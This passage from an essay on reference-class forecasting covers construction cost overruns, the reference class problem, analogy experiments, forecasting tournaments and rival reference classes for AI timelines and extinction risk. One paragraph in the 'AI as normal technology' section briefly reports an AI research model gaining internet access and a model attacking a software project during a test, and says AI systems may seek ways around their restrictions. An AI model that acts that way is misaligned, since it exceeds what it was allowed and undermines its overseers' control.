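Lovallo and Kahneman's own answer is $62 million because they moved the guess 60% of the way to the average instead of the correct 40%. Their formula would leave a studio's guesses unchanged if they were worthless, which is the opposite of what the method is meant to do.

### Roads, railways and a tram

The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg turned reference-class forecasting into a routine for governments. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) reports that railways cost 45% more than forecast on average, bridges and tunnels 34% more, and roads 20% more. New railways attracted about half the passengers predicted. Cost forecasts had not improved in 70 years. If poor data were the cause, we would expect about as many overestimates as underestimates, and some improvement as the data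 got better. Flyvbjerg blames optimism and planners who deliberately give low figures to win approval.

For the British government, Bent Flyvbjerg collected the cost overruns of past projects and calculated how much to add to a new budget. For roads he used 172 completed projects, and in 80% of them the overrun was no more than 32%. A planner who wants an 80% chance of staying within budget should add 32%, so a road estimated at £100 million gets a budget of £132 million.

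| Acceptable risk of going over budget | Add for a road | Add for a railway |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 40% |
| 20% | 32% | 57% |
| 10% | 45% | 68% |

Consultants first used these figures in October 2004, to review plans for a second tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter had estimated a basic cost of £255 million and added 25% for the unexpected, for a total of about £320 million. The figures for railways implied that the project needed a budget of £357 million for a 50% chance of staying within it, and £400 million for an 80% chance. Edinburgh later built a single line from parts of two planned ones, so these forecasts can't be compared with a final cost.

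Flyvbjerg's data are strong evidence that ordinary forecasts of construction costs are biased. In 2006 he could not yet show that reference-class forecasts were more accurate, because the method had been in use for less than two years. He also acknowledges that builders may spend a larger reserve simply because it is there, which would push the final cost toward the forecast.

Planners usually believe that their own project is better than average. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) warns that adjusting a forecast to reflect this belief can bring back the bias the method is meant to remove, and recommends adjustments only on strong evidence. *Should we build more large dams?* (2014), however, notes that the method captures risks common to a class but misses those specific to a project, and so adds a statistical model of how costs vary with a dam's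 features.

### Every case belongs to many classes

The first step of the method faces what philosophers call the *reference class problem*. To find the probability of a single event, we have to put it in a class, but it belongs to many classes that give different probabilities. Hans Reichenbach described this problem in 1949, in a passage quoted in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026).

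Lovallo and Kahneman's example is a company planning a plant that will make olefins, a group of basic chemicals, by a new process. The obvious reference class is existing olefin plants, but Lovallo and Kahneman suggest that other chemical plants built with new technology may be a better guide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of olefin plants and 60% of chemical plants with new technology went badly over budget. The ideal class would be olefin plants with new technology, but there may not be any. We can't work out the rate for that class from the other two, because rates of 10% and 60% in the larger classes are compatible with almost any rate among the plants that belong to both.

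The problem is most obvious for frequentists, who define an event's probability as its frequency in a class. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that other accounts of probability also face it. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* denies that it is really a problem, on the grounds that people construct probabilities and there is no single true one to find. That may be right as philosophy, but the chemical company still has to decide whether to budget for a 10% or a 60% risk.

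People who make thousands of forecasts can test which reference classes work. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem of choosing a class when someone makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. Theising, Wied and Ziggel (2021), in *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth*, ran such a test on data from 21,808 American companies from 1950 to 2019. For each company, they built classes of similar companies in various ways and compared the spread of growth in each class with the growth that followed. Grouping companies by industry, as analysts usually do, gave the worst results for forecasts one, three and five years ahead. The best classes consisted of companies whose profit margins had changed by similar amounts.

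So the class that seems natural can be a poor one, and it may take a lot of data to find that out. The test also checks only whether the forecast ranges are right on average over many companies. A class containing every company might do fairly well on it, even though such a class gives no information about any particular company.

Theising and colleagues also compared their method with the forecasts of 43 analysts, who expected Amazon's sales to grow by between 14% and 23% in 2019. Only about one in ten companies in the reference class had grown as fast as the most optimistic analyst predicted, and Theising and colleagues thought such a forecast needed good reasons. Amazon's sales then grew by about 20%. One success doesn't discredit the outside view, since some companies always grow faster than 80% or 90% of their class, but the analysts evidently knew something about Amazon that the reference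 class didn't capture.

### One case or many

Choosing a reference class requires the same judgement as choosing an analogy. When Lovallo and Kahneman prefer plants that use new technology to olefin plants, they are guessing that the newness of the process affects the outcome more than the product does. To make that guess, they have to judge what produced the outcome in past cases and whether it is present in the new one. These are two of the questions we asked of analogies, and a list of fifty plants doesn't answer them any better than one plant does.

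The two methods are therefore different in degree and not in kind. Suppose that three earlier films sold $20 million, $40 million and $150 million of tickets, and that you rate their similarity to a new film at 8, 6 and 1 out of 10. You could combine them in three ways:

| Method | Weight given to each film | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Closest analogy | All on the first | $20 million |
| Weighted by similarity | 8, 6 and 1 | $37 million |
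| Reference class | Equal | $70 million |

A forecaster who uses a reference class gives equal weight to every case in it and no weight to any other case. Using an analogy amounts to using a reference class with only one case.

Differences of degree can still matter, because with a single case you can't see how much outcomes vary, and you may stop looking too soon. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, it relied on the port of Milford Haven in Wales, which it considered the most similar site. Two researchers objected in 1986 that Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show it was safe. Ten years later a tanker ran aground near there and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, use this example to argue that people tend to find one analogy that supports their forecast and then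 stop.

A defined class also leaves an advocate less room to pick convenient cases, because she has to count the inconvenient ones too. But she can still try several classes and present the one that gives the frequency she wants. Dan Lovallo, a professor of business strategy, recommends in McKinsey's *How to take the ‘outside view’* that everyone involved agree on the cases before seeing the answer. The same rule would improve arguments from analogy, though people hardly ever follow it there.

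### Experts and eight conflicts

Green and Armstrong tested whether analogies improve forecasts when people use them systematically. They wrote short descriptions of eight real conflicts, disguised those that were already over, and e-mailed them to experts with three to six possible outcomes for each. Some experts chose the outcome they expected. Others listed as many similar conflicts as they could, rated each for similarity from 0 to 10, and noted which outcome it matched. These experts then made their own forecasts, but Green and Armstrong instead used as the forecast the outcome matched by the analogy each expert had rated most similar.

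| Conflict | Chance | Unaided | Structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile bid for a telecoms company | 25% | 0% | 8% |
| Artists occupying a gallery | 17% | 10% | 27% |
| Sports players' pay demand | 25% | 18% | 57% |
| Employee whose job was downgraded | 25% | 31% | 36% |
| Manufacturer's investment in new technology | 33% | 36% | 38% |
| Appliance maker's offer to a supermarket chain | 33% | 38% | 50% |
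| Two countries' dispute over a dam | 33% | 50% | 92% |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33% | 73% | 57% |
| **Average** | **28%** | **32%** | **46%** |

Unaided experts did barely better than chance. Experts using structured analogies did better than unaided experts in seven of the eight conflicts. Accuracy was 60% for experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one.

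The experiment has several weaknesses. Green and Armstrong did not assign people to the two methods at random. They also counted as unaided 44 forecasts by experts who had tried to think of analogies and failed. Those experts did about as well as the other unaided ones, so counting them as unaided did not create the difference between the methods. But people who can think of several analogies may know more about conflicts, and might have made better forecasts by any method. The 60% figure comes from only 23 forecasts. Much of the overall improvement comes from two conflicts, the sports players and the dam, and without them the averages are 31% and 36%.

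The results within the analogy group are more informative because they come from different uses of the same lists. In 22 cases, experts made a forecast that contradicted their own analogies. They were right 25% of the time, while the rule would have been right 45%. Green and Armstrong also tried four ways of pooling all 210 analogies, and these were only 39% or 40% accurate, compared with 46% for the closest analogy alone. This is some evidence that counting more cases doesn't always help. Thinking of several cases did help, perhaps because experts could then choose a better one to rely on.

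The experiment therefore supports careful analogy over unaided judgement. It provides little support for using a large reference class instead of a good analogy, because Green and Armstrong didn't ask anyone to build a reference class.

### Investments and films

*Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) comes closest to a direct comparison. In its study of private-equity investors, who buy and sell whole companies, a reference class performed better than a few analogies the investor already knew.

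Two accounts disagree about the size of the bias. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes a group of investors who planned a current deal step by step and expected a return of about 50%. When they filled in a table of similar investments, they found that this was more than double the return on the closest ones. Simple Model's *Challenges Forecasting Private Equity Returns*, which relies on a popular book's account of Lovallo's research, says that investors expected returns on their own deals to be 50% higher than on similar outside deals, and lowered their forecasts sharply when they noticed the gap. In both accounts the investors were inconsistent, but we would need to know what the deals eventually earned to tell which forecast was more accurate.

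In their second study, Lovallo and colleagues forecast film revenue. The best method mixed the two approaches, using a reference class of many films and giving more weight to those rated most similar to the new one. It produced better forecasts than standard statistical models. Lovallo told McKinsey that people rated each new film against 40 others after seeing only a poster and a short description. Adding their ratings to the usual information, such as budget, brought the average error down to 25%.

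Lovallo offered the method to the head of a film studio, who usually based a forecast on one earlier film and had never used more than two. The studio head put his average error at 100%, but his example was a film expected to make $100 million that makes $50 million or $150 million, which is a 50% error. Lovallo's claim that he could reduce the studio's errors by 75% is therefore rather imprecise. The studio head turned him down because he didn't want evidence that he should have chosen different films. Flyvbjerg has seen a similar motive in city officials who prefer a low estimate to an accurate one.

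Theising and colleagues point out that both these teams relied on people's judgement to choose similar cases. Cases that come to mind easily may have been overrepresented, even in the larger classes.

### Forecasting tournaments

The largest experiment took place in tournaments that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers gave probabilities for events such as a Russian missile test before a certain date. One of the competing teams, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned some of its forecasters to a training course of at most an hour and gave the others no training. One of the course's main lessons was to start from a comparison class and its *base rate*, meaning how often the event happens in that class.

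Trained forecasters were more accurate in all four years. Their Brier scores, which measure the squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, were 6% to 12% better than those of untrained forecasters. The improvement is modest, but large for an hour of training. Because forecasters were randomly assigned to training, this result is much stronger evidence than the study of eight conflicts.

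It is harder to know how much of the improvement came from comparison classes. By the end, they were only the first of ten principles the course taught under the acronym CHAMPS KNOW, which *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) spells out. In the last year, trained forecasters marked which principles they had used, and those who used comparison classes tended to do better than others on the same question. But forecasters chose when to use comparison classes, so the better ones may just have used them more often. In the first year, one group learned about base rates, while another learned instead to question assumptions and imagine best and worst cases, and the second group improved as much as the first.

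### How far the results apply to a new technology

All of these tests involved familiar kinds of event. There have been many pay disputes, company takeovers and action films, and most of the forecasters could learn within months or a few years whether they were right. Flyvbjerg accepts that a reference class is harder to choose for an unfamiliar technology, and that the outside view may miss extreme outcomes that have never happened.

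*The Outside View's Domain* is a dialogue in which one character objects that Kahneman generalised over cases almost as alike as flips of the same coin, while the other, Plato, generalises over processes with quite different mechanisms. Plato replies that pointing out differences is just the inside view again, and so inferior. His reply shows how reference-class forecasting can go wrong, because if any objection to a class counts as inside-view thinking, nobody can criticise a bad class. The success of base rates in predicting missile tests is no reason to trust a class whose members have little in common.

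McKinsey Quarterly argues more confidently that even a groundbreaking innovation has a reference class. Its example is the music company EMI, which developed the CT scanner in the 1970s. The inventor won a Nobel Prize, but EMI lost money and left the market after established medical companies overtook it. Lovallo suggests that EMI should have looked at other new medical technologies and at other companies entering an unfamiliar field. This is sensible advice, but he chose the reference class when he already knew the outcome.

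The example works because, although the scanner was new, plenty of companies had entered unfamiliar markets, and somebody could have counted how many made a profit. Past projects may similarly tell us a good deal about whether a new AI data centre will be late or over budget, but they tell us much less about whether a technology will do something that no technology has done. Even if none of fifty comparable technologies had caused some kind of disaster, the true rate could still be almost 6%, since a rate that high would produce no disasters in fifty cases about one time in twenty (0.942⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). That calculation also assumes that the new technology is no more dangerous than the other fifty, which is usually what people disagree about.

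The fourth step, judging how well people's guesses predict, is also difficult for a new technology. A studio can compare its old guesses with ticket sales, but nobody has a record of correct and incorrect predictions about superintelligence. Without one, we don't know how far to move a guess towards the class average, or whether guesses are usually too high or too low. Flyvbjerg, by contrast, could show that construction costs nearly always turn out higher than planned. A forecaster who therefore puts no trust in anyone's inside view has to use the class average unchanged, so the forecast depends almost entirely on the choice of class. *Model Combination and Adjustment* quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that everyone who uses the outside view seems to choose a different reference class.

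## Reference classes for AI and disputes over choosing them

Forecasters have compared AI with technologies that improved suddenly, long research projects, electricity and the internet, and the invention of farming. Each choice depends on a guess about which features of AI matter, and the resulting estimates differ widely.

### How often does progress jump?

The argument over whether people will get more than one try at aligning a dangerous AI is partly about whether AI will surpass human ability suddenly or gradually. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for sudden leaps in earlier technologies and measured each by how many years early it arrived, compared with the previous trend. For example, if a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, a new machine that takes it to 800 represents 100 years of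 progress in five years, or a jump of 95 years.

They examined 38 trends in about 21 areas. Twenty trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had at least one of a century or more. There were 88 jumps, but many came from patchy data, such as estimates of medieval book production, which made the trend hard to identify. Only 14 jumps, in 12 of the trends, were both longer than a century and clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. Ten events caused these 14 jumps, from an Egyptian pyramid to a superconductor discovered in 1987.

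The entries for flight and rocketry include these:

| Year | Advance | What jumped | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1919 | First non-stop flight across the Atlantic | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 years |
| 1942 | V-2 rocket | Altitude | 120 years |
| 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 jet | Airspeed record | 19 years |
| 1957 | R-7 intercontinental missile | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 years |

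Aeroplanes got faster fairly smoothly between 1903 and 1976, when only the Fairey Delta 2 advanced the airspeed record by more than ten years' worth of progress at once. But the speed of crossing the Atlantic jumped by centuries' worth. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) explains why. The Wright brothers' machine flew at about 30 miles per hour, roughly as fast as the best ocean liners of 1909, but it could travel only a few hundred feet. Aeroplanes improved for 16 years without affecting the Atlantic record. By the time one could fly the roughly 1,600 miles nonstop, it was about four times as fast as the fastest liner.

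The missile had to cause a jump. If we ignore air resistance and the Earth's curvature, a projectile fired at the best angle with speed *v* travels a distance *R* = *v*²/*g*, and its horizontal speed is *v*/√2. To cover 1,600 miles, or about 2,575 kilometres, it therefore needs a horizontal speed of

√(*gR*/2) = √(9.8 × 2,575,000 / 2) ≈ 3,550 metres per second,

which is about 6,900 knots. The aeroplane that jumped ahead of the trend in 1945 crossed at 288 knots. Any ballistic missile that could reach the other side at all would beat such speeds by a huge margin, and Grace points out that someone watching the progress of rockets could have predicted this.

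Something similar could happen with AI. An AI agent that makes a serious mistake every few hours may be useless for a month-long project, but steady improvement in its reliability could make it useful quite suddenly. People who tracked the error rate, rather than only finished projects, would see this coming.

Getting a probability from the survey is harder. According to Grace, the average trend had about one clear, century-long jump per thousand years, or a 1% chance per decade. But she also reports that 1.4% of new data points were jumps of this kind. If AI systems set a new record on some measure four times a year, they will set forty in a decade, and the chance that at least one is such a jump is 1 − 0.986⁴⁰, or about 43%. Both figures come from the same 38 trends, but they differ because people set records much less often in the past, and we can't tell from the data whether to count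 years or records.

The size of a jump can also depend on how someone draws the trend and what they measure. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early if we expected ships to grow exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years early on a curve that was already accelerating towards infinity. Nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years in energy per unit of weight, but were not clearly a cheaper way to cause an explosion. Because AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, it treats its figures as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are.

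Two of the trends concerned AI, in chess and image recognition, and neither jumped ten years ahead of its trend. This is only mildly reassuring, because ten years is a very long time in AI. A system two years ahead of the trend would not count as a jump in this survey, but its developers might have tested their safety methods only on much weaker systems. A jump can also be the start of faster progress. After 1956 the airspeed record rose by 129 miles per hour each year, up from 16 before. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change of pace like this, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump.

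### Counting the years without success

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asks when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who has been isolated since 1956, when AI research began as a field. Each year she learns how much effort researchers have put in and that they have not yet succeeded, but nothing about what their programs can do.

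The simplest way for her to make a forecast is Laplace's *rule of succession*. It assumes that every year has the same chance of success, and that before the first year all possible values of this chance were equally likely. After *n* years of failure, the probability that the next year also fails is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). To find the probability of *m* more failures, we multiply terms of this kind, and nearly everything cancels:

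(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) × (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3) × … × (*n* + *m*)/(*n* + *m* + 1) = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1).

The probability of success within *m* years is therefore *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). Davidson counted 64 years of failure by 2020, which gave him about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Repeating the calculation in 2026, for the next ten years, gives very different answers for different starting points:

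| Start counting in | Reason | Years without success | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | First digital computer | 81 | 11% |
| 1956 | AI research begins | 70 | 12% |
| 2000 | Computing comparable to the brain's becomes affordable | 26 | 27% |
| 2012 | Neural networks overtake other methods of image recognition | 14 | 40% |

None of these figures is a forecast. They illustrate how sensitive the rule is to the starting point, which people can reasonably dispute.

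Davidson's more serious objection is that the rule would have given AI researchers a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance in their first ten. Counting in months instead of years raises the second figure to 99%. Anyone who knew how long ambitious research usually takes would have started with a much lower probability.

He therefore replaces the 50% with a first-year chance of 1/*N*, chosen by looking at history. In his preferred version, the probability of success within *m* years becomes *m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1), and setting *N* to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. Here are the results for the ten years after 2026:

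| First-year chance | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% | 40% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 8.1% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 1/1000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

With a low first-year chance, the starting point hardly matters, but the choice of *N* matters a great deal. Davidson used four reference classes to choose it:

- **Ambitious technologies that a scientific field tried to build.** He lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. Allowing for the failures missing from such a list, he suggests 1/300.
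- **Inventions that transformed work and society.** There have been perhaps two in history, which suggests less than 1/130.
- **Transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020.** He assumes there were about ten and doubts that even one would arrive in the next decade, which suggests less than 1/100.
- **Notable mathematical conjectures.** Mathematicians have solved about one in 170 of the open ones each year. This class has the best data, but he thinks it is the least relevant.

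Davidson called all four arguments fairly weak and settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. He also tried counting researchers' total working time or the computing they used, instead of years. Both were growing quickly, so his central estimate for 2036 rose from 4% to 8% using working time and 15% using computing. His final estimate, averaged over many such choices, was 8%, and he found anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

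The method is most useful as a reply to people who think decades of failure show that AGI is far away. If the chance of success in the first year was 1/300, 64 years of failure reduce the annual chance only to 1/364. Someone whose initial estimate was low therefore has little reason to lower it much further.

It is much less useful as a forecast in 2026 than it was in 2021, because it deliberately ignores what AI systems can do. The woman in isolation would now learn more from using a current model for an afternoon than from seventy annual reports. Davidson thought ignoring capabilities made the near-term estimates too high, since the AI of 2021 was nowhere near AGI. After five years of rapid progress, it probably makes them too low.

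### AI as a normal technology

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus less on when AGI will arrive than on how quickly AI will change society. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" even though both transformed the way people live. They expect AI to have profound effects too, but over decades.

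In a World Bank talk based on the essay, Narayanan divides this process into four stages, each with its own speed limit. Researchers invent a method, such as large language models. Companies build products with it, individuals start to use them, and finally organisations and laws adapt. His example is the electrification of factories. Owners who just replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

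Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that people are adopting AI slowly as well. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. In a survey of American doctors, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

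This comparison works better than most as an analogy. It carries over one feature, the slowness of the effects, and identifies a cause: people and institutions take time to change how they work. That cause is clearly still present. It would weaken if AI systems could do the reorganising themselves, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a better design can't remove limits outside the system. Air traffic controllers, for example, still use technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks are well known. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

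*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects that gradual effects don't show that AI belongs with past technologies, because the effects may be gradual only at first. This objection is fair when applied to early adoption figures. Someone who expected superintelligence by 2035 could also have expected few doctors to consult chatbots in 2024, so the doctors' habits are little evidence against her view.

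The history of electricity is also a poor guide to safety. Narayanan and Kapoor say that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, which gives institutions time to respond. But the OpenAI model that gained internet access in 2026 was still a research model, and Claude Mythos 5 attacked a software project during a test. Hospitals' slow adoption of AI did not prevent either incident. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can control AI systems without aligning them, and that this needs no scientific breakthrough. They may be right, but electricity is a poor precedent for this because power stations don't look for ways around their restrictions.

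They do make a testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections. If AI outperformed them by a wide margin, that would be evidence against their view that human limits seldom leave machines much room to do better.

### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the invention of farming

The economist Robin Hanson would place AI in a much smaller class, alongside the transitions to farming and industry. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 225,000 years under hunting, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. The first transition made growth about 250 times faster, and the second about 60 times faster. If AI brought a third transition of similar size, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson also doubted that one AI project would suddenly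 overtake everyone else, because no single group had captured most of the gains from farming or industry.

So the outside view doesn't always favour modest forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor also use economic history, but they expect AI's effects to take decades. Their forecast differs because they compare AI with electricity, which arrived during the industrial era, rather than with the start of that era.

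In 2007 Hanson wrote that most ways of overcoming bias involve letting an outside view overrule an inside view. Yudkowsky replied the following year with a dialogue, *The Outside View's Domain*. In it, Plato argues that the dead return to life just as sleepers wake, and his opponent asks why life should resemble sleep rather than a candle, which burns out and does not relight itself. Each speaker finds his own reference class obvious and has no way to persuade the other.

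Yudkowsky's position, as the dialogue presents it, is that the right method depends on what people know about causes:

- If engineers understand every part of a new bridge, they can predict how it will behave although no bridge like it exists. The inside view is better here.
- If many people have attempted the same kind of task, such as writing a textbook, and usually underestimated the difficulties, the outside view is better.
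- If a process is poorly understood and works differently from everything in the proposed class, neither view may be reliable. People should still argue about its causes, since they can at least test claims about those.

One reader took this as an accusation that people who study social transitions are no more trustworthy than Plato. Another thought the accusation was fair, and compared Hanson's method to predicting the next Miss World's shoe size from those of the last four winners. A third suggested that the outside view was suitable for estimating how much progress a small team will make towards AI, but less so for estimating how powerful AI can become.

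The third reader's distinction is the most useful. Thousands of small teams have had ambitious plans, and their record is a good reason to doubt that any particular one will overtake the world. But only two transitions of the kind Hanson describes have occurred, too few to tell how much such transitions vary or whether AI would bring about a third. Hanson's figures do refute the claim that growth could never become much faster, because it did in both transitions.

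Yudkowsky's standard also applies to his own comparisons. Evolution and space probes differ from AI training in many ways, and his critics mostly dispute whether they share the causes that matter with it. He also gives Plato a good last reply, that two people who argue about causes may agree more easily but may only be agreeing on a mistake.

Kokotajlo complained in 2021 that people use "outside view" for too many things. It can mean counting cases in a reference class, but also extending a trend, drawing an analogy, deferring to experts, correcting for a known bias, or distrusting anything that sounds strange. The success of base rates in forecasting tournaments is evidence for the first method, but people also use it to make the others seem credible. He suggested that people name the method they are using. In those terms, Hanson is extending a pattern from two cases and Davidson is choosing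 a starting probability, neither of which is much like counting how many road projects went over budget.

### Can "AI is different" answer everything?

In 2026, some critics of arguments about AI risk raised the opposite worry, that people can dismiss any historical comparison by saying that AI is different. Someone defending the risk arguments can say that a superintelligence would find a way round the obstacles that slowed past technologies, or that none of the disasters we survived involved an opponent cleverer than us. The critics argued that since nobody has seen a superintelligence, defenders can give it whatever properties they need to escape the comparison, and no evidence about present systems will count against them.

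This is a serious problem, but people can avoid it by saying exactly what is different and why it matters. "AI is too powerful to compare with anything" excludes every reference class at once. "Developers can copy an AI system in minutes, whereas it takes years to train an engineer" is specific and can be checked, and it affects only comparisons that depend on a shortage of skilled workers. Anyone who makes this claim should also be able to say what would change their mind. For instance, if companies with unlimited copies of a capable system still took years to reorganise, a shortage of engineers would probably not have been what held them back.

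The critics also cite continuing disagreements among historians about what ended slavery, and among economists about how much the internet added to national income. They argue that if people can't explain past events, they should expect to do even worse at predicting a technology that has no precedent. This is a good reason for modesty, but it applies to reassuring forecasts as well. Forecasters also don't need to agree on causes to predict well. Pollsters, for example, can often predict an election without agreeing on why people vote as they do.

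AI sometimes does differ from the technologies it is compared with. Electricity did not automate all intellectual work, but nobody had reason to expect it to, because it could not write a contract or prove a theorem. The history of electricity is a reasonable guide to how long offices take to reorganise, but it provides very little evidence about how much office work AI will eventually be able to do.

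### What forecasters expected and what happened

Some forecasters have made predictions precise enough to check. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and experts made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives results for the first 38 of its 172 questions. These are the probabilities each group had given to what AI systems actually achieved:

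| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The experts and the superforecasters both expected much slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters did worse on all four tests. The four results are not independent, because language models improved faster than expected and this affected all of them. Multiplying the ratios between the groups' probabilities, as if the results were independent, would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. It is safer to treat the results as one large surprise, which favours the experts by perhaps 2 or 4 to 1.

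The forecasters were not too cautious about technology in general. They greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024. The median forecast was 320,000 tonnes among superforecasters and 600,000 among experts, but the actual figure was about 10,000. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither superforecasters nor experts, as individuals, beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. This supports trend extrapolation, although many of the questions suited it because they were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

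Forecasts over shorter periods have been better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares predictions with results. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best system scored 40.7%. On simple computer tasks, forecasters expected 60% and the result was 72.6%. Their worst miss was on the hacking test Cybench, where they expected 62% and the result was 82%. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that forecasters underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow but overestimated how much public attention AI would get.

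Kokotajlo's record is similarly uneven. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the technical predictions he made in 2021 about the years to 2026 were "eerily accurate", but his predictions about AI's effects on society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he has conceded. This fits their view that effects on society are harder to predict than the technology. We should also expect this if trends are a good guide to AI's abilities, since nobody has an equally smooth trend for politics.

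Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, but AI experts did too. Leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it, though only slightly. Developments they expected in six months generally took between six and 18. Todd's own predictions, made in March 2025 by extending trends, also underestimated progress.

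AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a less flattering record for the companies. By September 2026 it had graded five prominent predictions and found only one correct, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's that it would make radiologists obsolete. But the site picks the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than most, and it counts a prediction that came true six months late as a miss, just like one that was wrong by decades. Its results are compatible with Todd's.

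Predictions of when AI will match people at everything have moved earlier too. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, find this shift in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. Yet the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Some delay between inventing such machines and using them everywhere is reasonable, but a gap of 69 years suggests many respondents had no settled view. Sarma and colleagues also warn that very few long-range forecasts have reached their target dates, so nobody knows how well calibrated these predictions are.

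### From test scores to extinction

In a 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Any such estimate combines how likely powerful AI is by then with how likely it would be to kill everyone. The superforecasters were very wrong about AI's progress in the same tournament, but AI's test scores are evidence mainly about the first judgement, so that error doesn't show that they must also be wrong about AI's dangers.

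Suppose, with invented numbers, that a superforecaster gave powerful AI a 40% chance of arriving by 2100 and a 1% chance of causing extinction if it did. Her overall estimate would be 0.4%. She might raise the 40% to 95% because of recent progress, but her total would still be only 0.95%, less than a third of the experts' 3%. To match the experts, she would also have to raise the 1%. She might have some reason to, since faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe, but she couldn't tell from benchmark results how much to raise it.

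The Forecasting Research Institute also divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the short-term questions, and found almost no relation between accuracy and estimates of long-term risks. This result doesn't support either the low or the high estimates, because people can be good at predicting next year's test scores without knowing what goals a superintelligence would have.

More forecasts will help with the first judgement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts who make precise predictions about AI every month. The Forecasting Research Institute also puts these questions to superforecasters, who disagree widely among themselves. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the most optimistic quarter of them expected AI to solve at least 60% of the problems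 on a hard programming test by 2030, although the median forecast was low. The next group of questions from the 2022 tournament also comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

Checking the extinction estimates directly would take far longer. If we spread each group's risk evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, the experts' 3% implies a 99.7% chance that humanity survives until 2030, and the superforecasters' 0.38% implies a 99.96% chance. Survival until 2030 would therefore favour the lower estimate by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.003.
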